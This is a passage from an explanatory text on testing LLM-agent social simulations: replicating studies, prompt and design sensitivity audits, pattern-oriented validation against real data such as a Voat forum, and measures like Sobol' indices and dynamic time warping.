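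"Collective" may be a slightly misleading word for this, because the imbalance is in how a single agent responds to its history. A researcher could find it by giving one agent an invented memory, but not by testing agents that have no memory, which is a useful warning for anyone who checks agents one at a time before putting them in a group. Barrie and Törnberg argue that recall could explain the naming-game results, but Ashery and colleagues dispute that argument.

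The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks the model which letter Player 1 should pick. The program uses the answer as the agent's move, but the prompt doesn't tell the model that it is playing, which is easy to miss.

### Eight versions of the same experiment

Downes and colleagues built a baseline from their best reading of the paper's main text, then seven more versions that each changed one detail. They ran each version 20 times with 24 agents and the letters Q and M. The last column shows the first round in which, on average, at least 95% of meetings produced a match.

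| Version | Share of runs settling on M | Round of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 16.1 |
| Memory written as prose, not a table | 0.45 | 15.6 |
| Memory written in JSON, a data format | 0.30 | 17.6 |
| Oldest meeting listed first | 0.45 | 19.9 |
| Score covers the whole game, not five meetings | 0.35 | 14.9 |
| Different method of pairing agents | 0.55 | 19.4 |
| Random letter after an unreadable reply, with no retry | 0.35 | 15.3 |
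| Model addressed as a player | 1.00 | 5.3 |

The first seven versions gave results between 0.30 and 0.55. With 20 runs each, these results can't be distinguished from one another or from a fair coin. In the last version, which they call first-person, Downes and colleagues open with "You are playing a coordination game" and ask the model what it chooses. All 20 runs settled on M, about three times faster than the baseline.

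The original paper's main text states that the model acts as an outside observer, but someone who skimmed it could easily miss this and write the prompt as in the last version, which is the obvious way to have a model play a game. Downes and colleagues therefore present that version as an example of an overlooked instruction rather than a missing one, much like the order of events that Wilensky missed. The original's supplement settled four of the other five choices. It left open only how to handle unreadable replies, which hardly mattered because just 0.4% of replies were unreadable.

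The experiment is good evidence that one overlooked sentence can change a result, but poor evidence about whether the original finding holds. Downes and colleagues used a different base model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a slightly higher randomness setting. Their baseline agents also chose M 68% of the time with an empty memory. The original claim was about agents with no initial preference, so this rebuild couldn't test it.

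The baseline groups settled on Q more often than M, despite the agents' initial preference for M. Downes and colleagues think this was probably chance. But across all seven observer versions, M won only 56 of 140 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. This could be a real group effect that runs against the agents' first choices, but confirming it would take a larger experiment, because the versions differ and pooling them wasn't planned in advance.

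The baseline's wording also differs from the original. Ashery and colleagues asked the model which letter Player 1 *should* pick, but the rebuilt prompt has *will* in place of *should*. A model might answer differently when it gives advice than when it makes a prediction. The original paper's main text describes the task as forecasting, so the rebuild matched that description but not the original program. The jump from 0.35 to 1.00 is also harder to interpret, because the last version both made the model a player instead of an observer and replaced a prediction with a choice. Either change could have caused the difference.

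### What 28 papers left open

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 language-model simulations published between 2023 and 2026. For each item in the five blocks, they asked whether a reader could determine the answer from the paper and its linked materials alone. They looked most closely at each simulation's main call, which produces the agents' behavior.

None of the 28 papers fully specified its main call to the language model. In 236 of 306 judgments (77%), the papers didn't give enough information to determine fully how the program built prompts or handled replies. They gave no usable information in 43% of judgments and partial information in another 34%. Information was incomplete in 96% of the judgments about handling replies, compared with 62% of those about building prompts. About 85% of the papers didn't describe how the program handled retries, and 93% didn't report how often replies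 failed.

Papers that drew conclusions about policy described their calls less completely, scoring an average of 0.72 out of 2, than papers that made claims about mechanisms, which averaged 1.00. Downes and colleagues didn't test this difference statistically, and the policy simulations also tended to be more complicated.

The 77% is a rough figure because one person did all the scoring with a new scheme. The scheme also counts every detail equally, including some that probably make no difference, as the unreadable replies in the naming game showed. Nobody can tell in advance which details those are, which is a good reason to write them all down. Downes and colleagues haven't yet shown that people rebuild simulations more accurately when they work from a completed ODD+LLM description.

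### Same code, new code or a new base model

"Replication" can refer to three different exercises with language-model simulations, and each tests something different.

The simplest check is to run the original code again. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) did this with GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the stock recovers fully. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

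Curvo and colleagues had to update the code because it relied on outdated software and its setup files didn't work. They then ran eight of the original base models three times each. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake for all 12 months, and the other six models emptied it within two months. These results matched the original outcomes.

This shows that the published code produces the published pattern, but it was a fairly easy test. *Cooperate or Collapse* set the randomness of replies to zero, so the model always picks its most likely next word, and runs with the same base model tend to be alike. Rerunning the code also repeats any bugs in it. If the program had doubled the fish before the catch instead of after, both teams would have got the same wrong numbers.

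Writing new code from the published description can expose bugs and gaps, as Edmonds and Hales's replication did with the tie-breaking rule. Wilensky and Rand recommend making a first attempt before contacting the original authors or studying their code, because the second team may otherwise copy the first team's habits without noticing. They still want replicators to get the code eventually, since comparing the two programs line by line can reveal differences missing from the published description.

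AI is reducing the work needed to rebuild a simulation. *A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (Crooks, 2026) describes using GPT-5.4 in two roles to rebuild a NetLogo model in Mesa, another modeling toolkit. One role planned and checked the work and the other wrote the code, while a person reviewed each phase. The two versions showed the same broad patterns across 729 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. Because the AI worked from the original source code, the project tested whether the results held up in a new language and toolkit, but not whether the written description was enough to rebuild the model. Giving several AI coders only the description would test that. The description would probably be ambiguous wherever their programs differed, although coders built on the same language model might all fill a gap with the same guess.

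Neither exercise can detect an artifact of the base model or the prompt if both teams use the same ones. If the agents segregate because their base model has memorized Schelling's result, they will also segregate in the second team's program, so a successful replication is very weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

Changing the base model can reveal some of these artifacts. In GovSim, Curvo and colleagues found that agents running on DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake's fish stock, but agents running on GPT-4o-mini did not. In every GPT-4o-mini run, the five agents took 20 tons each in the first month, emptying the lake. A researcher who had tried only one of these models could have concluded that AI agents manage shared resources well or badly, depending on the model.

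Agreement between different base models is more reassuring than agreement between two teams using the same one, but the models aren't independent. They may have memorized the same famous experiments and give polite responses in the same situations. A prompt that steers one model will probably steer the others. A team should also change only the base model when comparing results. Downes and colleagues changed the model, its settings and the wording together, so nobody can tell which change made their baseline differ from the original.

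When base models disagree in a study of AI agents, the disagreement is a finding, and the researcher can report which models overfish. If the study is about people, at least one of the models is wrong about them, and the researcher can find out which only by comparing the results with human data.

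## Does the result survive small changes in wording and design?

Teams that rebuild a simulation often change details by accident, as Wilensky did with the order of events. In sensitivity analysis, modelers vary details on purpose and measure how much the results change. Schelling did a little of this when he moved the agents in two different orders from the same starting board and got segregation both times.

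### Changing one factor or many

The simplest method is to change one factor at a time. A modeler might start from a Schelling board with a threshold of 50% and 30% of the squares empty, then try thresholds from 10% to 90% while keeping everything else fixed. Next the modeler returns the threshold to 50% and varies the share of empty squares. Plotting the results shows whether segregation rises gradually or jumps.

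Changing one setting at a time misses effects that require two changes at once. Suppose quarrels spread through a simulated forum only if agents both see many posts and remember many rounds. In the baseline, the feed and the memory are both short. Lengthening either one alone has no effect, so the modeler wrongly concludes that neither matters.

The problem gets worse as the number of factors grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* offers a geometric proof that changing one factor at a time is inefficient, and Saltelli (2016) reports that with ten factors it leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. That figure comes from scaling each factor to run from −1 to 1, so that the combinations of two factors fill a square and those of three fill a cube. The settings tested by changing one factor at a time all lie inside the largest circle or sphere that fits. The circle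 covers 79% of the square and the sphere 52% of the cube, but the equivalent shape in ten dimensions covers only 0.25% of the space.

Global methods vary all the factors together. One of the most common divides the variance of the results among the factors. The first-order Sobol' index of a factor *X*ᵢ for a result *Y* is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*),

or the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeler fixed *X*ᵢ. In the forum example, let *Y* be 1 if quarrels spread and 0 if they don't, and let the feed and memory each be long half the time. Quarrels spread in a quarter of the runs, so the variance of *Y* is 3/16. They spread in half the runs with a long feed and in none with a short one, so the variance of those two averages is 1/16. The index for the feed is therefore 1/3, as is the index for memory. The remaining third comes from their interaction.

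Trying five values of each of ten factors would take almost ten million combinations, so global methods use samples. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), screening, which only separates important factors from unimportant ones, takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs for *p* factors and *r* repetitions of the design. Sobol' indices need roughly *r*(*p* + 2) runs, but with a much larger *r*. With ten factors, screening with an *r* of 10 takes 110 runs, while Sobol' indices with an *r* of 1,000 take 12,000. At $5 a run, the low estimate given earlier for a simulation with 100 agents, screening would cost $550 and Sobol' indices $60,000.

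### What counts as a small change to a prompt?

A change to a prompt should count as small if it keeps the meaning, so that a person reading either version would learn the same things about the agent and its situation. Raising a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 is clearly a small change, but prompts have no such scale. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole persona as a table may leave its meaning intact.

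Agent-based models already included some factors without a numerical scale, such as the order in which agents act. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, designed a procedure that covers them. But a persona can be phrased in too many ways to list, unlike the order of acting, for which a modeler can list a few sensible options.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change in wording keeps the meaning. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, tested a simulated epidemic in which ChatGPT decided each day whether each of 100 agents would stay at home. Changing the original prompt from saying that the agent "knows about" a virus to "is aware of" made no significant difference. Changing it to "learns about" lowered the share of agents going out by about 10 percentage points at a given level of infection.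 The researchers had expected this drop, because someone who has just learned of a virus may be more cautious. If so, the new verb changed the situation described to the agents, and they reacted sensibly to it.

They also expected more agents to stay at home when told they had enough savings, but more went out. Changing the agents' names had no significant effect. Each experiment had only five runs, and the analysis treated days within a run as separate observations, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. The model also dates from 2023. Still, the experiment is a useful reminder that agents don't react to every change of wording.

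If researchers disagree about whether two prompts mean the same thing, they could give both versions to human participants. If people behave the same way with either version and the agents don't, the difference in the agents' behavior is very likely an artifact.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes of representation from changes of design. A change of representation presents the same simulation differently to the language model, for example by turning a persona from prose into bullet points. A change of design alters the simulation itself, for example by letting agents remember four rounds instead of two. Results should usually stay the same when only the representation changes, but may reasonably differ when the design changes. Some changes are hard to classify, such as addressing the model as a player instead of an observer, as Downes and colleagues did.

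### One persona in three formats

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported tests of small changes in both wording and design. In their first experiment, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times with each of four base models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

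Ye and colleagues gave both agents the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for weaknesses to exploit. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, as a bullet list and as a table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bullet list, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). Average payoffs fell by 1.48 points per round.

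The paragraph and the list differ somewhat in wording. The list has a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive," while the paragraph mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence, and this difference could have made agents more aggressive. But the table repeats the list's four instructions word for word, adding only labels such as "Goal" and "Style," and GPT-5.2 agents given the table cooperated 97.0% of the time. So layout and labels alone made a large difference for GPT-5.2. Gemini agents cooperated about 36 points less with either the list or the table than with the paragraph, which suggests wording mattered more for them.

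Ye and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the game and how it presented the history of earlier rounds. The prompt described the game in standard terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk. It presented the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table below gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

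| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have found the persona's format fairly harmless.

The results also contain a difference that Ye and colleagues don't discuss. With GPT-5.2, the moral description raised cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard one, so cooperation under the standard description was at most 80.7%. But in the persona experiment, the same persona and payoffs produced 98.2% cooperation. The instructions for the two experiments appear to differ slightly. For instance, the standard description in the second experiment adds that the goal is to maximize total points. Such details may have changed cooperation by more than 17 points,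 almost as much as the deliberate switch to moral language.

Ye and colleagues changed the three features one at a time, so their experiment has the weakness that Saltelli describes. They varied how the history was presented only with the paragraph persona, and it might matter much more with the bullet-list persona. Testing all 36 combinations would have been feasible, since running each one 30 times would take about 21,600 calls per model, fewer than a single run of some larger simulations.

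The number of unreadable replies in each format is also worth checking. After an unreadable reply, the program prompts the agent once more, and if the second reply is also unreadable, it counts the agent as defecting. A format that led to more unreadable replies would therefore make its agents look less cooperative.

### What interaction adds

A change in wording could have a larger or smaller effect when agents react to one another. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each language-model agent play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

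For each opponent *o*, let Δₒ be the change in the agent's average cooperation rate when the persona's format changes. Sensitivity is the size of this change, ignoring its direction. The formulas are

*S*_fixed = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|) / 4

*S*_LLM = |Δ_LLM|

*A* = *S*_LLM − *S*_fixed,

where Δ_LLM is the change when two language-model agents play each other. A positive *A* means that interaction amplified the effect of the wording, and a negative *A* means that it dampened the effect.

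For GPT-5.2, replacing the paragraph with the bullet list changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against the four programs and 75.2 points between two agents, so *A* = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. One plausible reason is that when one agent defects, the other defects in response, which leads the first to defect again. *A* was also positive for Claude (0.462) and Gemini (0.287). For DeepSeek, the effect shrank from 10.1 points against the programs to 1.3 points between agents, so *A* was about −0.09.

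The same model can be sensitive to wording in one setting and barely sensitive in another. When Ye and colleagues compared the paragraph with the table, GPT-5.2's sensitivity was 0.589 against the programs but only 0.012 when agents played each other. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper by the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026), helps explain the difference. It reports that against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2 more points per round than agents with the paragraph, which is the full difference between always defecting and always cooperating. Agents with the table exploited an opponent that never retaliated but cooperated with each other. A researcher who studied only pairs of agents would have thought the two formats were interchangeable.

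*A* may also combine the effect of interaction with the effect of how the prompt described the opponent. Agents playing a program were told that the opponent followed a fixed policy, while agents playing another agent were told that the opponent was a model with the same kind of prompt. An agent told that its opponent is a similar model might expect it to make the same choice, and cooperate for that reason. Using one neutral description of the opponent in both cases would separate the two effects.

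### Who replies to whom

In the second experiment, which used the social-media simulation described earlier, agents had fixed opinions about regulating advanced AI. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether agents form an echo chamber by mostly replying to and reposting those who agree with them. Their main measure, stance assortativity, is

(observed same-group share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

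If 60% of replies and reposts stay within a group and chance would give 40%, assortativity is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

The agents' personas were written either as bullet points, with opinions as numbers, or as prose, with opinions in words. With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same kind of action with both formats in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1%. The 55.1% understates agreement because decisions where neither version had a target, such as writing a new post, are counted as mismatches. There is also no baseline comparison between two runs in the same format, which would differ somewhat by chance.

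The effect on the network is firmer evidence. Prose lowered assortativity by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.035 with Gemini, but did not change it significantly with Claude or with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which replaced V3.2 in this experiment. Prose also lowered the share of interactions within a group, a simpler measure of the echo chamber, by 5.1 points with GPT-5.2, but raised it by 7.2 points with DeepSeek.

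Ye and colleagues also changed the design. Raising each agent's chance of being active in a round from 30% to 50% increased assortativity with all four models, by 0.068 to 0.108. Extending the memory from two rounds to four increased assortativity with every model except GPT-5.2. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten had little effect. For GPT-5.2, reformatting the persona had nearly three times the effect of raising the chance of being active.

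The May paper has slightly different figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including a drop of 76 points where the October paper has 75.2. The echo-chamber results differ more. With GPT-5.2, feed size had a significant effect in May and activity rate did not, while the October paper found the reverse, which suggests that sensitivity analyses need replication too. The May tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so one of those results may be due to chance.

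### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose an audit called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It lists 13 kinds of choice that researchers can vary. Five concern representation, such as formatting and the order of instructions, and eight concern design, such as the base model, the memory and the network.

No study can test everything, so stronger claims need wider audits. For an exploratory claim, researchers should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. To claim that a mechanism causes the result, they should also vary the agents, memory, rules of interaction, environment and measurements. Advice on policy needs the widest and most precise audit. Ye and colleagues also recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism, trying more than two versions of each, and testing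 several model families before making claims about language-model agents in general.

This is a sensible answer to the objection that full audits cost too much, but it leaves open how many wordings are enough. A random sample of wordings would help, because researchers could estimate how much of the variance comes from wording and how much from chance differences between runs.

The audit has five steps:

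1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it.
2. Decide which changes are relevant to the claim, in the sense that they correspond to something in society or theory.
3. Choose the versions, models and number of runs, and record them before seeing any results.
4. Report how large the effects are and how uncertain.
5. Limit the claim to what the results support.

A claim is robust if it holds under every change tested, scope-limited if it holds only under some relevant conditions, and implementation-sensitive if an irrelevant change overturns it. If there is too little evidence to decide, the verdict is inconclusive. Ye and colleagues rate the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive because it fails when the persona is formatted differently, and that formatting has no counterpart in society.

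Their verdict on the echo chamber claim changed between the two papers. In May they called it scope-limited because the share of interactions within a group rose from 46.2% to 54.2%, crossing their 50% dividing line, when the starting network linked more like-minded agents. With three groups, however, 50% is not the share expected by chance. In October they called the claim inconclusive because they had not specified what counts as an echo chamber. The later verdict is better, and it shows why the first step matters.

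The second step could let researchers explain away unwelcome results. Ye and colleagues class the activity rate as irrelevant to echo chambers, but how often people use a social network seems like a fact about society. A researcher who decides whether a setting is relevant only after seeing the results could present an artifact as an interesting condition.

### Recall and tipping points

A result can stay the same under every rewording and still be wrong. If agents segregate because their base model memorized Schelling's result, they may do so whether their personas are written in prose, bullets or a table. Researchers can check for this recall by using the unusual settings suggested earlier for docking, where the memorized result would be wrong. *The PIMMUR Principles* also uses rewording, but to test whether agents recognize the experiment.

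An unstable result can be correct. Some societies are close to a tipping point, as Granovetter's crowd can be, and a simulation of one would be wrong if its outcome didn't jump after a small change.

The Prisoner's Dilemma may also have a tipping point, since agents that answer defection with defection can settle into either lasting cooperation or lasting conflict. The confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 75.2-point drop implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. Cooperation with the paragraph was almost always near 100%, so most of this variation must come from the runs with the bullet list. Cooperation in those runs averaged 23%, and the standard deviation around that average could be at most 42 points, if every run had either complete cooperation or none. Since 35 points is close to that maximum, the runs probably split into some with a lot of cooperation and many with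 hardly any.

To test whether such a tipping point is real, researchers can vary a meaningful parameter in small steps and repeat the series with several wordings and base models. In this game, they could raise the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 3.5 points to 5.5. If cooperation collapses at about the same reward each time, the tipping point is a robust feature of the simulation. If it always collapses but at different rewards, they can claim that a tipping point exists but not where. If it collapses with only one wording, the jump is probably an artifact of that wording. Plotting individual runs also helps, because near a real tipping point they should cluster around two outcomes, with few in between.

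## Does the simulation match several real-world patterns at once?

Varying the wording and the settings can show that a tipping point is a stable feature of a simulation, but not that any real society has one. To find that out, modelers need data about the society, and a single fact is rarely enough. *SocioVerse2*'s three kinds of agents all produced a heavily segregated city, so observing that a real city is segregated would not have ruled out any of them.

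Ecologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* gives the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. More than one mechanism could cause the cycles, but other patterns narrow the choice, such as how the cycles vary with weather, latitude and the type of predator. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented this approach as a general strategy. The modeler picks several patterns observed at different scales, runs models built on rival explanations, and discards the models that fail to reproduce the patterns.

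### A beech forest

Without people, beech forests would cover large areas of central Europe, but most regions no longer have any natural ones to study. Ecologists therefore built a model called BEFORE, described in *Reconstructing spatiotemporal dynamics of Central European natural beech forests* (2004). An old beech forest is a mosaic of patches at different stages of development. Earlier models reproduced this mosaic by making each patch pass automatically from one stage to the next, so the modelers had more or less built the pattern into the rules.

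BEFORE's developers also wanted to reproduce the forest's vertical structure, which required trees of different heights. *ODD Description of the BEFORE Beech Forest Model* (Railsback and Grimm, 2011) describes the forest as a grid of 54 × 54 cells, each about the area one very big beech covers. Every cell has four layers: seedlings, juveniles up to 20 meters, a lower canopy up to 30 meters and an upper canopy up to 40 meters. Each time step represents 15 years. Trees in the upper canopy compete for space, and when one dies, its neighbors in the cell widen their crowns. If a gap remains, trees from the lower canopy grow into it. Storms also blow trees over, and a falling tree can damage trees in the next three cells downwind.

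The program labels each cell's stage only afterward, by how much of the cell each layer covers, and has no rule for which stage a patch enters next. In the "optimal" stage, for example, the upper canopy covers at least 85% of the cell and each lower layer covers at most 10%. The mosaic must therefore come from competition for light and from storms.

The developers then examined results they had not used to design the model, including the ages of the canopy trees and the locations of very old "giants." These also agreed with observations from old forests. These matches are better evidence than the mosaic because nobody had adjusted the rules to produce them.

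### Why several weak patterns can beat a strong one

Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues (2021), in *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, call a pattern strong if it points clearly to the process behind it, and weak if many processes could produce it. One weak pattern rules out few possible processes, but several together can rule out as many as a strong pattern, or more.

Suppose a wrong model matches any one weak pattern with probability 0.4. If the matches are independent, it matches four such patterns with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Matching all four is therefore a stricter test than a single strong pattern that 5% of wrong models match.

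| Patterns matched (invented numbers) | Wrong models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passing model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak pattern | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Four, independent | 2.6% | 66% | 4% |
| Four, with one shared cause in the wrong models | 40% | 66% | 38% |

In the last row, whatever makes a wrong model match one pattern also makes it match the other three. Testing the extra patterns then rules out no more wrong models but still rejects some sound ones, so matching all four is slightly weaker evidence that a model is sound than matching one.

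No part of BEFORE was trained on text about beech forests. A base model, though, was probably trained on a great deal of text about online forums, and recall of that material could produce a realistic number of users, realistic topics and realistic quarrels all at once. The researcher therefore has to do more than count matched patterns, and look for ones that a single shortcut, such as recall, would be unlikely to produce together.

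Gallagher and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a match for each pattern, and collecting simulated data in the same way as the real data. For instance, if a forum's archive lacks deleted posts, the researcher should remove a similar share of posts from the simulation's log. They also recommend reserving some patterns for testing the model after calibration. The developers of one elephant model calibrated 11 unknown parameters on one population and then tested the model on other family groups.

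They also suggest replacing an assumption with one known to be wrong. If the match gets worse, the pattern depends on the original assumption. If it doesn't, matching the pattern was no evidence for that assumption.

### A simulated forum and a real one

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) made one of the most thorough comparisons of this kind in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct website similar to Reddit, in 30-day runs. The agents ran on an uncensored version of the language model Mistral, because ordinary assistants tend to be too polite for such a forum. The agents had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier items when they opened a thread.

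Tomašević and colleagues calibrated the simulation on ten 30-day samples of Voat data. They then compared 30 runs with a separate set of 30 real 30-day periods. Toxicity in the table is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. The core is a small, densely connected set of users within the largest connected group.

| Pattern | Simulation | Voat | Tuned to Voat? |
|---|---|---|---|
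| Users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Threads started | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | Yes |
| Users in the largest connected group | 406 | 414 | No |
| Share of that group in the core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Interacting pairs that interact again | 5.9% | 8.7% | No |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 | No |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | 0.189 | No |
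| Threads started by the most active 1% | 5.1% | 30.4% | Partly |

The first three rows match by the paper's standard, overlapping 99% confidence intervals. These matches mostly reflect calibration, since the designers set the population and activity rates to get such numbers. The standard is also lenient. The simulation has 4.6 more daily active users than Voat, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the mismatch would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. The simulation produced too many comments even with tuning, because replies set off further replies in ways the settings don't control directly.

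Among the patterns nobody tuned the simulation to fit, its closest match is the size of the largest connected group, though having the right number of users must have helped. The core of that group is too large and too loosely connected, and users return to the same people too rarely. Tomašević and colleagues think the agents' lack of memory is partly responsible, which is plausible because an agent that can't remember an opponent has little reason to seek them out again.

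Toxicity shows why it is useful to compare patterns at different levels. Average toxicity across all texts was modestly higher in the simulation (0.143) than on Voat (0.119). But simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones, so the two errors partly cancelled. The overall average would badly mislead a researcher testing a filter for opening posts.

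In the paper, 99.6% of the simulation's topics had a counterpart on the Voat forum, but a high score was easy to reach. The designers had given the agents links from Voat and technology-related interests, so their conversations were unlikely to stray far from the forum's topics. The criterion for a match was also loose. In one run, a topic about voters and ranked-choice voting counted as matching one about layoffs in Silicon Valley. The figure also doesn't measure how many of Voat's topics appeared in the simulation. Each run had about 24 topics and the Voat sample had 140, so a simulation could miss most of what people discussed and still score nearly 100%.

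In a smaller set of 10-day runs, Tomašević and colleagues did something close to the test with a wrong assumption by replacing the personas with neutral ones. Average toxicity fell by 47%, but the number of comments and the range of topics hardly changed. The personas therefore affect toxicity, and a realistic number of comments is almost no evidence that the personas are right.

### Averages, spread and tails

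Users started an average of about 0.97 threads each in the simulation and 0.96 on Voat. But the most active 1% started about 5% of the threads in the simulation and 30% on Voat (medians over the 30 runs and the 30 real periods). The simulation would therefore greatly underestimate how many threads the forum would lose if it banned those users. The difference in concentration is probably due to the simulation's limit of ten actions each time the program activated an agent. The paper's statistical fits are consistent with such a limit.

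The runs also vary too little. The standard deviation of the number of users was 30 between runs and 170 between real periods. A forecast of next month's users based on the simulation might range from 550 to 670, while two standard deviations around the real average span about 250 to 930. Homogeneity among agents is only one possible reason. Another is that every run had the same settings, whereas the real periods come from different points in a forum's life, with different numbers of members and different news to discuss. A fairer comparison would vary the starting population and the news between runs.

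Tomašević and colleagues tested whether the simulated community as a whole was realistic. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) tested how well agents imitate particular people. They had a small Llama model imitate individual users of X, either from examples in the prompt or after further training on users' posts, and compared the sentiment of each imitation with that of the real message. For English replies, the sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.39 with prompting and 0.59 with further training, but for German replies the correlations were only 0.07 and 0.25. Evidence from an English-speaking forum is therefore a poor reason to trust the same method in German. Good imitation of single messages also wouldn't guarantee that the community has a realistic core or realistic heavy posters, so a simulation should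 be checked against real patterns in both individual messages and the community.

### Data from after the training cutoff

The Voat data come from 2014 to 2020, years before the base model was trained, so the model may have learned from Voat itself, from copies of its posts or from articles about it. A model cannot have seen the real data it is supposed to reproduce if those data were recorded after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

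A model can match some data from after its training cutoff by repeating patterns from older data. For example, a forum in late 2026 probably has a few heavy posters and many silent readers, just as forums did in 2020. The most useful later data come from periods when something changed. If a site changed how it ranked posts after the cutoff and its heavy posters left, a simulation that also loses them has passed a much harder test than one that reproduces an ordinary month.

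Researchers who switch to a newer base model have to check again that their test data postdate the training cutoff, because the new model may have been trained on data the old one hadn't seen. If the developer doesn't publish a cutoff, data collected after the model's release are safer, provided the researcher keeps using that version.

### Comparing the whole course of events

Monthly totals don't show the order in which things happened. A simulated public might calm down after a crisis because officials reassured it or because it lost interest, and the final level of anger could be the same. In *SLALOM* (April 2026), Lee and Seering compare a simulation that reaches the right result by the wrong process to a stopped clock, which sometimes shows the right time. They propose applying pattern-oriented modeling to the course of a simulation.

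The method has two parts. The first is a series of gates, each of which sets a lowest and highest acceptable value for a measure over a period of time. A run that falls outside any of these ranges drops out. The second part, dynamic time warping, scores how closely the remaining runs follow the real course of events, while allowing for differences in speed.

Suppose a real forum had 1, 4, 2 and 1 quarrels in four successive weeks. A simulation produces 1, 1, 4 and 2, the same outbreak a week late. Comparing week by week gives differences of 0, 3, 2 and 1, a total of 6. A second simulation with 2 quarrels every week has a total difference of 4, although it has no outbreak.

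Dynamic time warping lets one week in either series correspond to several in the other, as long as the order stays the same. Let *sᵢ* be the simulated value in week *i* and *tⱼ* the real value in week *j*. The algorithm fills in a grid with the lowest total cost of aligning the two series up to each pair of weeks:

*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*sᵢ* − *tⱼ*| + min[*D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1), *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)]

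The first cell is just |*s*₁ − *t*₁|, and cells on the top and left edges use whichever earlier neighbors exist. For the late outbreak, the grid looks like this:

| | Real week 1: 1 | Real week 2: 4 | Real week 3: 2 | Real week 4: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated week 1: 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulated week 2: 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulated week 3: 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Simulated week 4: 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

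The distance is 1, the number in the bottom right corner. The best alignment pairs both quiet simulated weeks with the first real week, then the simulated peak with the real peak, and the simulated week with 2 quarrels with the real week with 2. The distance isn't 0 because the simulation stops before its quarrels fall back to 1. The simulation with no outbreak still has a distance of 4, so the ranking of the two simulations reverses.

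This tolerance is a drawback when timing matters. A health agency that wants to know when panic will peak should not use a measure that doesn't penalize a late peak. Lee and Seering also note that the method can't handle events that loop or branch, and that it needs detailed records over time, which social scientists often lack.

To build gates from real data, they used recordings of 15 four-person teams designing a product. They divided each team's meetings into 100 equal intervals and measured how unequally members spoke, how much their ideas differed, and how similar their language styles were. The gates extend two standard deviations above and below the teams' average. For instance, speaking inequality averages about 0.48 a quarter of the way through a team's meetings and 0.32 at 70%, on a scale where 0 means everyone speaks equally.

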